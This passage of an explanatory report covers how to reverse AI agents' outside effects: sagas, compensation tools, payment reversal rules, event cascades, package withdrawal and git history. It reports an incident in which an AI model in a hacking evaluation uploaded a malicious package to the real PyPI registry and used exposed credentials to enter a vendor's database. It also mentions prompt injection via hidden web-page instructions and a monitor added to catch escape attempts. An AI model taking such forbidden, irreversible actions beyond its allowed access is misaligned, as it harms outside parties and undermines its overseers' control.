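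Crane's post is an angry account by the injured party, and its judgements of Cursor and Railway should be read with that in mind. But Crane saw the rebuilding first-hand, and Railway has confirmed both the deletion and the recovery.

### Sagas

PocketOS mostly had to put missing records back, but the firm with 50 desks has to reverse an action. Often the unwanted action is one of a series. The standard method for reversing a series is the saga, which the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987.

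A conventional database transaction makes several changes as a unit, so that either all of them take effect or none do, and it usually locks the data involved until it has finished. That is impractical for a job that runs for hours or involves several companies. A hotel won't freeze its bookings while a traveller looks for a train. A saga instead splits the job into smaller steps, each of which takes effect at once, and pairs every step with a compensating step. Write *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ for the steps and *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ for their compensations. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs

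*C*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₂, …, *C*₁.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives the example of a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel there and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight to Berlin.

Steps are undone in reverse because later ones can depend on earlier ones. If an agent opens an account with a supplier and then places an order through it, closing the account first might leave no way to cancel the order.

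A compensation is itself an action in the outside world, so it can go wrong. The supplier may refuse the cancellation, or the agent's permission may have expired. The cancellation request may also get no answer, which, as Zhu and colleagues point out, leaves the firm with another unknown outcome. Cancelling the monitors would be especially risky because the supplier might reply that it has no such order, and then receive the delayed order a minute later. Eight monitors would then arrive after the firm believed it had dealt with the problem.

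Corrections also have to happen in time. A cancellation that reaches the supplier after the van has left won't stop the desks from being delivered. In an early version of Zhu and colleagues' software, the planner kept waiting for more information before removing an old configuration, so it missed the deadline for switching on the replacement.

Compensation has side effects even when it is prompt and successful. The cancellations Chang and Geng describe follow the airline's, hotel's and railway's policies, so they may incur a fee. The hotel may sell the room to someone else, so an agent that tries to rebook it may not get it back. If the original step sent the traveller a confirmation email, the cancellation sends a second email without removing the first.

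A saga also needs a record of which steps have finished, and that record belongs with the gateway log, outside the recovery boundary.

### Compensation software for agents

Few agent systems have a mechanism for reversing outside effects. Ding and colleagues found any rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and some of those restore only an agent's internal state or its workflow.

Chang and Geng's SagaLLM applies the saga to groups of cooperating agents. A language model drafts a plan, the user approves it, and the software carries it out as a saga. It keeps a record outside the model's conversation of the completed actions, the data they used and the dependencies between them. Separate agents, which see only a small part of the task, check for violated constraints.

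A March 2025 study tested its method on four scheduling problems, alongside Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1. In one problem, a driver called Pat reaches an airport at 12:40 to collect wedding guests, and at 1:00 an accident triples travel times nearby. DeepSeek R1's new schedule had Pat setting off for the airport at 1:05, although Pat was already there. A restored agent can also plan a step that has already happened, and a separate log of completed actions is a sensible remedy in both cases.

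The study provides little evidence about compensation, though. It discusses the problems case by case and gives no success rates. The problems were hypothetical, so there were no real bookings to cancel. On the wedding problem, o1 also produced a workable schedule without SagaLLM, although Chang and Geng consider that schedule less precise than it could have been.

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe a program that leaves less of the recovery to the language model. RAC records every tool call in a lasting log. When a call fails, it first retries the call if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the same thing. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log and compensates for every completed action, then adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context. Developers can specify which tool reverses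 which, for example "cancel flight" for "book flight". If they don't, RAC asks a language model to work out the pairs, which brings back some of the unreliability that the design is meant to avoid.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and a plain LangGraph agent. On existing benchmarks, RAC did about as well as SagaLLM or slightly better, usually at lower cost. The differences were larger on three new problems with failures the instructions hadn't mentioned. The table shows successful runs out of three, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

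| Problem | LangGraph with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the first two | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Three runs per problem are too few for precise comparisons. The SagaLLM column needs extra caution because the published code failed when Perera and colleagues ran it, and they had to repair it. The flight problem is the most relevant here, since the agent can solve it only by reversing its earlier bookings. When Perera and colleagues repeated this problem with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system, including RAC, failed all three runs. They suspect hallucination but call for more results before drawing conclusions.

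Compensation can become a problem in itself. Without its usual limits, SagaLLM made ten new plans for a permanent breakdown and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. In a simulation this wastes computing time, but a real supplier that received thousands of cancellations would probably block the account.

RAC has two limits here. It compensates for everything in the log, so in the office supplies example it would cancel the 20 chairs along with the 50 desks. This is reasonable for a trip that is useless without its flight, but wasteful after a rollback in which most of the agent's actions were fine. RAC also treats any tool with no known compensation as having no side effects, so it would ignore a sent email just as it would ignore a file read. Perera and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that raising an error for every such tool would interfere with normal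 use, since even a print command has no "unprint". Their objection holds for commands that show text on a screen, but RAC cannot distinguish these from commands that print on paper.

### The replay-or-fork rule

SagaLLM and RAC reverse an agent's actions, while ACRFence is meant to stop a restored agent from repeating them. Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence alongside their experiments with duplicate transfers. It would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call with its result. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally change between attempts, such as reference numbers and timestamps, and compare those that reflect the agent's intent, such as the amount and the recipient.

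If the new call matches an old one, ACRFence replays the logged result without causing any new external effect. If the call differs, ACRFence blocks it, shows the agent the earlier entry, and lets it proceed only after the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work (a fork). If the call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent before it tries.

With the office supplies, an agent that tried to reorder the chairs would get the old confirmation back. If it tried to order 5 desks, it would see the entry for 50 before placing another order. Forking wouldn't cancel the 50, however, so the firm would still need a compensation. The rule also offers little help with the monitors, because no answer ever came and the log therefore contains no result to return.

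Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the attack but didn't build the defence, so the defence's error rate is unknown. They note that the comparing model could misjudge a call or be misled by one designed to deceive it. Legitimate repeats, such as a second instalment of $500, are a likely source of errors, as they are for keys computed from a request's content. If the first payment's result were replayed, the agent would wrongly conclude that it had paid the second instalment. A language model that can see the context might do better than such a key, but that needs testing.

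### Could outside services do more of the work?

So far the firm has had to piece together what happened from its own log and whatever the supplier lets it look up. In *Tracking State Footprints* (2027; first published October 2026), Mraz, Şerban and colleagues propose that outside services help track and undo changes. Every task would carry an identifier, which a service would store with each change the task made and pass on to any other services it called. If the task went wrong, the software coordinating the agents could request that each service revert everything under that identifier.

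They also propose that changes stay tentative until the agent confirms them, or else come with a defined compensation. Each operation would declare whether it only reads data, whether it is safe to repeat, and which other operation, if any, can reverse it. Railway's 48-hour delay is a modest version of a tentative change, applied to a single operation.

Identifiers would make the five orders much easier to reconcile. With them, the supplier could list everything the agent's task had ordered, which would show at once whether the agent had ordered the carpet. If the supplier also refused any late request from a task the firm had called off, a delayed order for the monitors could no longer take effect.

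No one has tested this part of the proposal. Mraz and colleagues tested agents that work in parallel and interfere with each other, using two Claude models on four coding tasks and averaging results over five runs. In one task, a plan that respected the dependencies between agents finished 1.23 times as fast as working in sequence. This supports tracking what each task reads and writes, but the experiments involved no reversals by outside services.

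The proposal also leaves hard questions open, some of which Mraz and colleagues list. An agent's task can run for hours, but a service can't hold tentative changes indefinitely. If the service cancels them after a fixed time, it will sometimes cancel work that was just slow. Services would also have to agree on a common way to pass identifiers along, which they have little reason to do until many of their customers' agents use it.

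*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) made an earlier case for shared rollback services. In its example, two users let their agents trade on condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other into breaking its rules. Reviewing requests for reversal would take human or AI labour. Users might also supervise their agents less carefully if the operator of the rollback service bore the cost of their mistakes. A supplier that let every firm's agent cancel an order for 50 desks for free would soon be paying for many careless orders, so cancellation fees would probably survive even in a system designed for reversals.

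## Can a payment made by an agent be reversed?

A payment can often be reversed, but not by restoring the firm's ledger or its bank's. If the bank restored its ledger to 10:00, before the agent paid the supplier $500, its records would no longer match those of the supplier's bank, which has already credited the supplier. The firm recovers the money only if someone cancels the payment before it settles or sends the money back afterwards.

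### One $500 payment by different routes

Suppose the agent has paid a US supplier $500 by mistake. The firm's options depend mainly on how the agent paid.

| Route | Who can reverse it | Time limit | Must the supplier agree? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card: void | The supplier | Until the payment settles, often within a day or two | Yes | Usually nothing, once the bank releases the reserved money |
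| Card: refund | The supplier | Set by the supplier and its payment processor | Yes | Two entries on the statement, and often a processing fee for the supplier |
| Card: chargeback | The firm's card issuer | Commonly up to 120 days under card network rules | No, but it can contest the claim | Two entries, and a dispute fee for the supplier |
| Bank debit | The firm's bank, if the debit was unauthorised | About two banking days for a business account, 60 days for a personal one | No | Two entries, and any debt to the supplier |
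| Wire | The banks, in limited cases | Easiest before the bank accepts the order | Often, in practice | Wire fees and possibly the bank's costs |
| Instant transfer | Usually only the supplier | Final within seconds | Yes | Two transfers |
| Cryptocurrency | Only the supplier, once the network confirms the transfer | None | Yes | Two public transfers, network fees and any change in price |

A card issuer first reserves the money and pays it out later, at settlement. A void cancels the payment before settlement, while a refund is a new payment that returns the money. If the supplier refuses both, the firm can ask its card issuer for a chargeback, which takes the money back through the card network. Chargebacks work well when goods never arrive, but less well for agents' mistakes, because the supplier can often show that it received a valid order and delivered what was ordered.

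With a bank debit, the supplier collects the money using an authorisation the agent gave it. The firm can tell its bank to stop the debit before it goes through. After that, a business has so little time to return an unauthorised debit that a firm that checks its statements monthly will usually miss the deadline.

Instant transfers and cryptocurrency payments are the hardest to reverse. The sender's bank can ask for an instant transfer back, but the recipient can usually refuse. A cryptocurrency network has no bank to make such a request, and coins the agent sent to an address nobody controls are lost.

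A full refund can still leave the firm with a loss. If the agent converted $500 into €450 and the euro then fell by 2%, a refund of €450 is worth only $490, before any conversion fees. The firm must also record both the payment and the refund in its accounts, and the two may fall in different tax years. In the US, paying with cryptocurrency generally counts as selling it, so the firm may need to record the agent's payment separately for tax.

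### Cancelling a wire

Most business wires in the US come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. New York's version appears in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025). A firm can cancel a wire if its bank has a reasonable opportunity to act before accepting the order. Once the bank has accepted the order, the firm needs the bank's agreement or a transfer-system rule that allows cancellation.

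Once the supplier's bank has accepted a payment order, it can be cancelled only if it was unauthorised or resulted from one of three mistakes: the payment was a duplicate, the recipient wasn't entitled to it, or the amount was too high. If a restored agent pays the same bill twice, the second $500 payment is a duplicate and qualifies. A payment for goods the agent should never have ordered probably doesn't qualify, because the supplier is entitled to the price.

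Even a valid cancellation doesn't guarantee recovery. The supplier's bank can reclaim the money only as far as the law on mistaken payments allows. If a bank agrees to try, the firm must cover the bank's losses and expenses, including reasonable legal fees, even if the attempt fails, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. That risk isn't worth taking for $500, so the firm should probably start by asking the supplier to return the money.

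### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank learned how expensive a refusal can be after a mistake that involved no AI agent. The bank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On August 11, 2020, it meant to pass on a $7.8 million interest payment to the lenders, according to the law firm Herrick (2022). Instead it sent them almost $900 million (Disney, Berger and McCamus, *Citibank Gets Its Money Back*), which was enough to repay the whole loan.

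Another law firm, Choate (2022), puts the amount lenders agreed to return at about $385 million. Fund managers acting for other lenders refused to return more than $500 million, and in February 2021 a district court let the lenders keep it. Someone who receives money by mistake must normally give it back, but under New York's "discharge for value" rule, a creditor may sometimes keep a mistaken payment that settles a debt if it had no notice of the mistake. The judge found that the lenders had believed in good faith that Revlon was repaying its loan early.

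Seward & Kissel's *Down to the Wire* (2022) reports that a federal appeals court vacated that judgment on September 8, 2022 and sent the case back to the lower court. The appeal opinion, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), distinguished an earlier New York case in which the mistakenly repaid loan had already been due. The principal of Revlon's seven-year loan, made in 2016, wasn't due until 2023, so the exception didn't protect the lenders. Citibank had to litigate for two years to get this ruling.

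The same exception could apply to a duplicate payment of $500. If the firm owes the supplier another $500 that is already due, and the supplier reasonably takes the second transfer as payment for it, the supplier may be able to keep the money. The transfer would then have settled a different debt from the one the firm recorded. Reconciliation should therefore include the supplier's open invoices as well as the bank statement.

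### Is an agent's mistake an "unauthorised" payment?

Suppose a customer gives a shopping agent a debit card and asks it to buy a $50 lamp, and the agent buys a $500 lamp. The customer authorised the agent but not the purchase. For an ordinary mistake like this, US rules point fairly clearly towards the customer bearing the loss. However, *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026), consumer guidance from October that originated at the personal finance site NerdWallet, calls the legal protections "murky".

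Regulation E covers electronic payments from personal bank accounts, including debit card payments. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer makes it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The official commentary adds that a customer who gives a card to a relative or coworker is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given. The customer stops being liable for later transfers once they tell the bank that the person may no longer use the account.

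These rules define a person as a human being or an organisation, so they don't directly address software. The customer loses under both of the obvious readings. If the agent is a tool, like a web browser, the customer made the payment. If the company running the agent is the "person", the customer gave it access and it exceeded its authority. A court could still adopt a third reading. Financial lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer law and lead to lawsuits, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

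The credit card rules in Regulation Z lead to much the same result. Implied and apparent authority also count under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, and the commentary makes a cardholder liable when a person given the card exceeds the authority granted. A lot depends on how the payment is classified, as the table shows for one $500 payment.

| How the agent paid | Customer's maximum loss if the payment is unauthorised | Customer's loss if the agent only exceeded its authority |
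|---|---|---|
| Credit card number, entered online | $0 | $500 |
| Stolen debit card, personal account | $50 if reported within two business days of learning of the theft; up to $500 after that | $500 |
| Wire, after the bank followed an agreed security procedure | Usually $500 | $500 |

Regulation Z generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but the cardholder owes nothing when someone without authority orders goods online using only the card's details. The debit card limits are in the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains that when nobody used a card or other means of access to the account, the customer owes nothing for unauthorised transfers made up to 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the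 first one. The customer may be liable for later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented.

A small firm has less protection than a consumer. Regulation E doesn't cover its business account. Regulation Z's limits do apply to its credit card, but a company with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms.

A firm may be bound by a wire that its agent had no authority to send. Under the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2026), an order generally binds the firm, "whether or not authorized", if the bank acted in good faith and followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. An agent that has the firm's credentials can pass such a procedure. But the bank must also have followed any written restrictions from the firm on which orders to accept, provided they arrived in time and were consistent with the agreement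 between them. A firm that lets an agent send wires can therefore tell the bank in writing to reject, for example, any wire above $200 or to a new recipient.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that current practices for card payments look robust because a chargeback can often undo a purchase that the customer believes was outside the agent's authority. Card issuers may reverse such purchases in practice, since they can waive a customer's liability and network rules can be more generous than the law. But the commentary on Regulation Z gives the customer no right to such a reversal.

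A customer should still report the mistake promptly. Regulation E requires the bank to investigate a claimed error, and *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) gives the usual deadlines as ten business days for a preliminary decision and 45 days for a final one. Errors include "incorrect" transfers, but a bank that sent exactly what the agent requested probably hasn't made an error. If the report also withdraws the agent's authority and the agent later repeats the payment, the customer has a much better case that the repeat was unauthorised.

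### Consent in the UK and the EU

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, regardless of who made it. A customer who never agreed to buy a $500 lamp could therefore argue that their agent's payment for it was unauthorised. But customers give consent in a form agreed with their bank, such as a password or an approval in an app, and the bank could argue that an agent which completed this step gave consent for them.

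A record that someone used the card doesn't necessarily prove that the customer consented to the payment, so the bank needs more evidence than that. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must generally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer has up to 13 months to report it. The customer can lose at most £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, which might include giving an agent their password. UK banks must also reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into making bank transfers, but that scheme doesn't cover an agent's mistake when no fraud is involved.

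### Banks' new terms for agents

US banks responded to the uncertainty in late 2026 by changing their terms and restricting agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions on its banking platforms. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and JPMorgan Chase is keeping outside agents off its systems until its own protective tools are ready. The banks also have a commercial motive, since agents could move customers' idle cash into accounts that pay more interest. By one estimate, paying 3% on such deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year.

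In November, Citi changed its terms to treat everything an outside agent does with a customer's permission as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent (송, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, 2026). Wells Fargo also told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026).

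For personal accounts, the clause on hacking may not be enforceable. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* describe a customer who shares account details with a company that a fraudster then hacks. A transfer made by the fraudster is unauthorised, and no agreement can waive the customer's rights under the law. The FAQs don't mention AI agents, but a hacked agent provider looks very similar. It is less clear whether a payment is unauthorised if the fraudster tricks the agent into making it without obtaining the account details, for instance with instructions hidden on a web page, because the agent is using access that the customer willingly gave it.

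Neither government statements nor new payment technology has settled who bears the loss. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that businesses can't abdicate responsibility when their agents go wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), but his statement is not a rule. Albu reports that officials think the law may need clarifying. A New York enforcement attorney has argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). This is a good argument because the provider can improve the agent, while the bank usually sees only the payment, not the instruction behind it.

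Better records of that instruction would at least make disputes easier to decide. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard launched programmes that help merchants recognise agents and give agents restricted card credentials. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates that the customer signs cryptographically. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes this protocol and proposes adding blockchain software that checks each payment against the customer's mandate. A $50 limit in the mandate would have blocked the $500 lamp purchase. But a mandate, like any single-use approval, needs a lasting record that it has been used, or a restored agent could pay with it twice.

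## What happens to the automated processes an action has set off?

Changing one record can start work in several other systems, and rolling back the record does not stop or reverse that work. Suppose an online shop's agent marks an order for a $300 coffee machine as shipped at 9:00, although the machine is still on the warehouse shelf. At 9:20 an employee notices and restores the shop's order records and the agent's conversation from an 8:55 checkpoint.

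By then the order system has emitted an event, a short message saying that a record has changed. The event goes to the courier through a webhook, an automatic request to an address the courier has registered. Inside the shop, it goes into a message queue, which stores messages until programs are ready for them. The invoicing, stock and reporting programs each take a copy, act on it and save the details in their own databases. According to *Tackling Consistency-related Design Challenges of Distributed Data-Intensive Systems* (2021), several services in an online shop often have to store the same order.

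| Service | What the event set off | What the service still holds after the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Invoicing | Emailed the customer an invoice for $300 | An unpaid invoice for an order that the shop now lists as unshipped |
| Courier | Booked a collection for 11:00 | The booking, which the shop can cancel for free until 10:00 |
| Reporting | Added $300 to the day's sales and sent managers a report at 9:15 | The extra $300, in its database and in the managers' mailboxes |
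| Stock | Nothing yet, because the program is down for an update | A waiting message that will cut the count from 12 machines to 11 |

The stock count becomes wrong only after the rollback. At 9:25 the program restarts, reads the waiting message and deducts a machine that is still on the shelf. An employee who checked the count at 9:20 would have found it correct.

When the machine really ships that afternoon, the order system emits a new event with a new identifier, so the other services process it as a new shipment. Unless someone has already corrected their records, the customer gets a second invoice and the stock count drops to 10.

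### Chains of rules

A program that reacts to one event can cause others. Customers of ServiceNow, a platform large firms use to manage equipment and requests, can write business rules that run whenever certain records change. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) defines a cascade as a chain in which one rule's output triggers another, and notes that a single user action can set off dozens of rules.

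In an example from *World of Workflows* (2026), a benchmark on this platform with about 4,800 business rules, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. One workflow lowers the clearance of anyone with more than three items. Another then takes away any item that requires a higher clearance than the employee now has. The agent sees only that its requests succeeded. Taking back the two new items wouldn't undo these changes, because neither workflow restores the clearance or returns the removed items.

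Undoing a cascade requires knowing which rules ran. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) tests whether agents can work out 25 hidden rules by changing records and watching what else changes, and notes that nobody can list the rules in a live business system. Tool descriptions don't supply this information either. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) surveys 98,291 tools that public servers offer through the Model Context Protocol. Many carry the protocol's standard labels, but these give only coarse hints about a single call and can't fully express any of the properties needed for safe recovery, such as whether a further call can cancel the effect.

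A log outside the recovery boundary, like the gateway log used in reconciliation, can record the start of a chain. *AtomicFaaS* (2026), a design for cloud platforms, writes each entry before it forwards the call, so a crash can't leave an effect without a record. With such a log, the shop could find and cancel its courier booking. But the log wouldn't contain any calls that the courier's computers then make to drivers or partner firms, because those calls don't pass through the shop's platform.

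### Why a correcting event doesn't simply reverse the first

A second event could be sent to report that the order hasn't shipped. The rollback may not send one, because a restore can write old rows back into a database without emitting events. If the shop sends the correction itself, it isn't guaranteed to arrive exactly once or in the right order. *Uncovering the Hidden Potential of Event-Driven Architecture* (2023) lists duplicate and out-of-sequence events among the known problems of event-driven systems.

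Suppose the correction tells the stock program to add one machine. If the program has already deducted one and the correction arrives twice, the count goes from 11 to 13. Numbering the events lets the program detect the repeat, but numbering alone can cause a different error. If the correction, number 8, arrives before the original event, number 7, the program raises the count to 13 and then discards number 7 as out of date, leaving the count wrong. It is safer for each event to state the order's current status, which the program can compare with what it has already done. Here it has deducted nothing, so it would leave the count at 12.

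Some services do not process corrections. The courier's webhook may accept only new shipments, so the shop has to cancel by phone or on a website. Invoicing programs often do not allow an invoice to be deleted once the customer has it, and require a credit note, a second document that cancels the amount owed.

A credit note can itself do harm if the shop issues it without checking that the customer was invoiced. If the invoicing program had failed at 9:01, an automatic credit note would give the customer $300 they weren't owed. Trofimov and Novikov count any compensation that depends on guessing whether the original action took effect as an error, even when the guess is right. They accept a program that checks first and compensates only if the action took effect.

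The courier also has a deadline. If the cancellation waits in a queue until 10:05, the shop may have to pay for a driver who finds no parcel. After stopping its queues, as in any reconciliation, the shop should therefore deal with the courier before the invoice, even though the invoice went out earlier. Others can see the intermediate states, a limitation of sagas that *A Reversible Perspective on Petri Nets and Event Structures* (2023) also notes. For example, a customer who phones at 9:30 may hear that the courier isn't coming but the invoice is still due.

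A successful cancellation also doesn't undo what outsiders have already done in response to the original action. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it, and call this "phantom compensation". They conclude that the sender can prevent it only by controlling whether and when outsiders see the effect. In the shop's case, a half-hour delay on the webhooks would have been enough, like the gate that Atomix puts in front of emails.

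### Withdrawing a published package

Unlike the shop, which knows who receives its webhooks, a developer who publishes software usually doesn't know who installs it. Most programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that developers download from a public registry such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Often no person decides to download a particular version, because a build pipeline, an automated series of steps that assembles, tests and sometimes installs a program, can fetch the newest version of every package each time it runs.

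Automated pipelines can spread a new package release very quickly. In early 2026, attackers published harmful versions of litellm, a popular Python package. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The first warning from a user came after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of litellm installations take the newest version. One pipeline may download the same package many times a day, so the download count doesn't show how many people were affected. But if an agent published a faulty release of such a package, it would reach those pipelines just as quickly.

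The two registries have quite different rules on withdrawal.

| Measure | Who can use it | Effect on new installations |
|---|---|---|
| npm: unpublish | The owner, within 72 hours, if no other public package depends on it. After 72 hours, it must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week | Blocked |
| npm: deprecate | The owner | Still possible, with a warning that the owner writes |
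| PyPI: yank | The owner | Installers skip the release unless a user asks for that exact version |
| PyPI: delete | The owner, at any time | Blocked |
| PyPI: quarantine | PyPI's administrators | Blocked for ordinary users |

PyPI is unusually permissive about letting users delete what they've published. Woodruff and Challande (2024), in *PEP 763*, compared 13 registries and found that nine restrict or forbid deletion by users. They proposed a 72-hour limit on deletions from PyPI, but withdrew the proposal in September 2025 after a discussion showed that the Python community's proposal process might be the wrong place to set PyPI's policies.

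None of the five measures affects copies already installed, and programs that a pipeline built with the faulty release keep running with it. If the release was malicious, it has probably already done its damage. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), 94.4% of the malicious PyPI packages studied attacked during installation. Existing users need a notice and a corrected version, and new credentials if the package stole theirs.

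Deletion can also hurt people who had no problem with the package. In July 2022 the maintainer of the Python package atomicwrites deleted the project without realising that this would also remove every earlier release. Builds that depended on it failed, including those of the widely used testing tool pytest, until PyPI's administrators restored the package by hand. Woodruff and Challande add that deletion hampers investigators, who need to see what the package contained. Deprecating or yanking a merely faulty release and publishing a fix is therefore usually better than deleting it.

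npm never lets anyone reuse a version number, even after the owner has unpublished that version. This helps after a rollback, because if the restored agent has forgotten publishing version 2.4.1 and tries again, npm rejects the second attempt. The rule works like an idempotency key that never expires, though the agent may respond by publishing the same faulty code as 2.4.2. If the agent tries to clean up by unpublishing every version, no one can undo that, and npm accepts no new version, including the corrected one, for 24 hours.

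Removing a package from the npm registry doesn't necessarily remove it from the registry's mirrors, which are copies that other organisations run. An older npm blog post, *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, mentions several thousand mirrors that received each new package within two to three seconds. When an owner unpublished a package, npm sent the mirrors a deletion event but couldn't make them act on it.

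*An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) explains that PyPI's mirrors can also keep deleted packages, because some mirroring software doesn't carry over deletions. *IntelliRadar* (2024) found over 1,000 malicious packages on PyPI mirrors, and *Cutting the Gordian Knot* later found over 4,500. These totals don't show a trend, since the researchers used different detection methods. PyPI now publishes a machine-readable status for each project, but mirror operators still have to set up a check for quarantined projects. For the programming language Go, *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found 390 cases in which Go's download service still supplied a malicious module after its source had disappeared from GitHub.

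PyPI recommends that users protect themselves with a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. Three days would have been more than enough in the litellm case. But a user who already has the faulty release may also have to wait three days for the fix, unless the updating tool exempts security updates, as two popular ones do.

### The package Claude Mythos 5 uploaded

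In July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos 5 as an agent in a hacking exercise built by an outside partner, Irregular. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The model uploaded three versions of a malicious package to the real PyPI registry.

*Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026), a journalist's newsletter, uses PyPI's public log to date the package's upload to July 18. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, doesn't give the date. The log shows a quarantine within 18 minutes, while Anthropic writes that the package was available for roughly an hour. Quarantine and removal are separate steps, which may explain the difference. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically.

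In that time, 15 outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them. One vendor's scanner exposed its credentials, and the model used them to get into the vendor's live database. The package had far fewer installations than litellm because it was new and no other software depended on it.

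Nobody at Anthropic knew about this for almost a week. The company began searching its test transcripts on July 23, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident, and by the next day had found this case and two others. On July 27 it notified Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations. It had reached two of them by July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It also informed the PyPI team, and by September it had notified all affected parties.

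Resetting the test environment would have returned the exercise's own machines to their starting state, but it would not have affected the package on PyPI, the copies on 15 scanners or the vendor's exposed credentials. The reset could also have hidden the problem, since the next run would have started from a clean environment. Anthropic found the upload because it had kept the transcript.

The model said it believed it was in a simulation, but that belief offered no protection. In July Anthropic largely accepted the belief as the explanation, but in September it concluded that the model had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but didn't clearly change its behaviour. It stopped trying to upload the package by the original route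 only when a message stated outright that the system it was contacting was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the replays.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has since added a monitor that watches internal tests for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, and blocks the action before the tool call runs. It also asks its partners to verify, before every evaluation, that the environment is sealed.

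## Why do pushed commits survive a force-push or a deleted repository?

Coding agents also publish code by pushing commits to a hosting service such as GitHub. When a commit contains something it shouldn't, people usually try to remove it by force-pushing, which replaces a branch's history on the server, or by deleting the repository. The commit then disappears from the project's page, but anyone who has its identifier can often still read it.

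Suppose an agent maintains a small firm's booking website in a public GitHub repository. It pushes three commits:

- Commit A creates the home page.
- Commit B adds a payment page and, by mistake, a settings file with the secret key to the firm's payment account.
- Commit C corrects a spelling mistake.

An employee notices the key and restores the agent's sandbox from a snapshot saved just after commit A. The sandbox now has only that commit, but GitHub still has all three.

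### How Git loses track of a commit

Git, the version control program that GitHub runs on, stores every commit as a separate object. GitHub's *Scaling monorepo maintenance* (2021) explains that a commit refers to all of the project's files at that moment and to its parent, the commit before it. Commit C therefore also contains the key, even though the agent only corrected a spelling mistake in that commit.

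Git computes each commit's identifier, a string of letters and digits, from the commit's files, details such as the author and date, and the identifier of its parent. Changing a commit therefore changes its identifier. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting "snowball effect" in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*. Removing the key from commit B produces a new commit, B′, and its child C then has to become C′ because its parent has changed. If a million commits had followed B, Git would have to replace all of them.

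A branch is a movable pointer to a single commit. Git finds the rest of the history by following each commit to its parent. GitHub's *Scaling Git’s garbage collection* (2022) calls an object reachable if Git can get to it this way from at least one branch or tag (a fixed label, for instance for a release).

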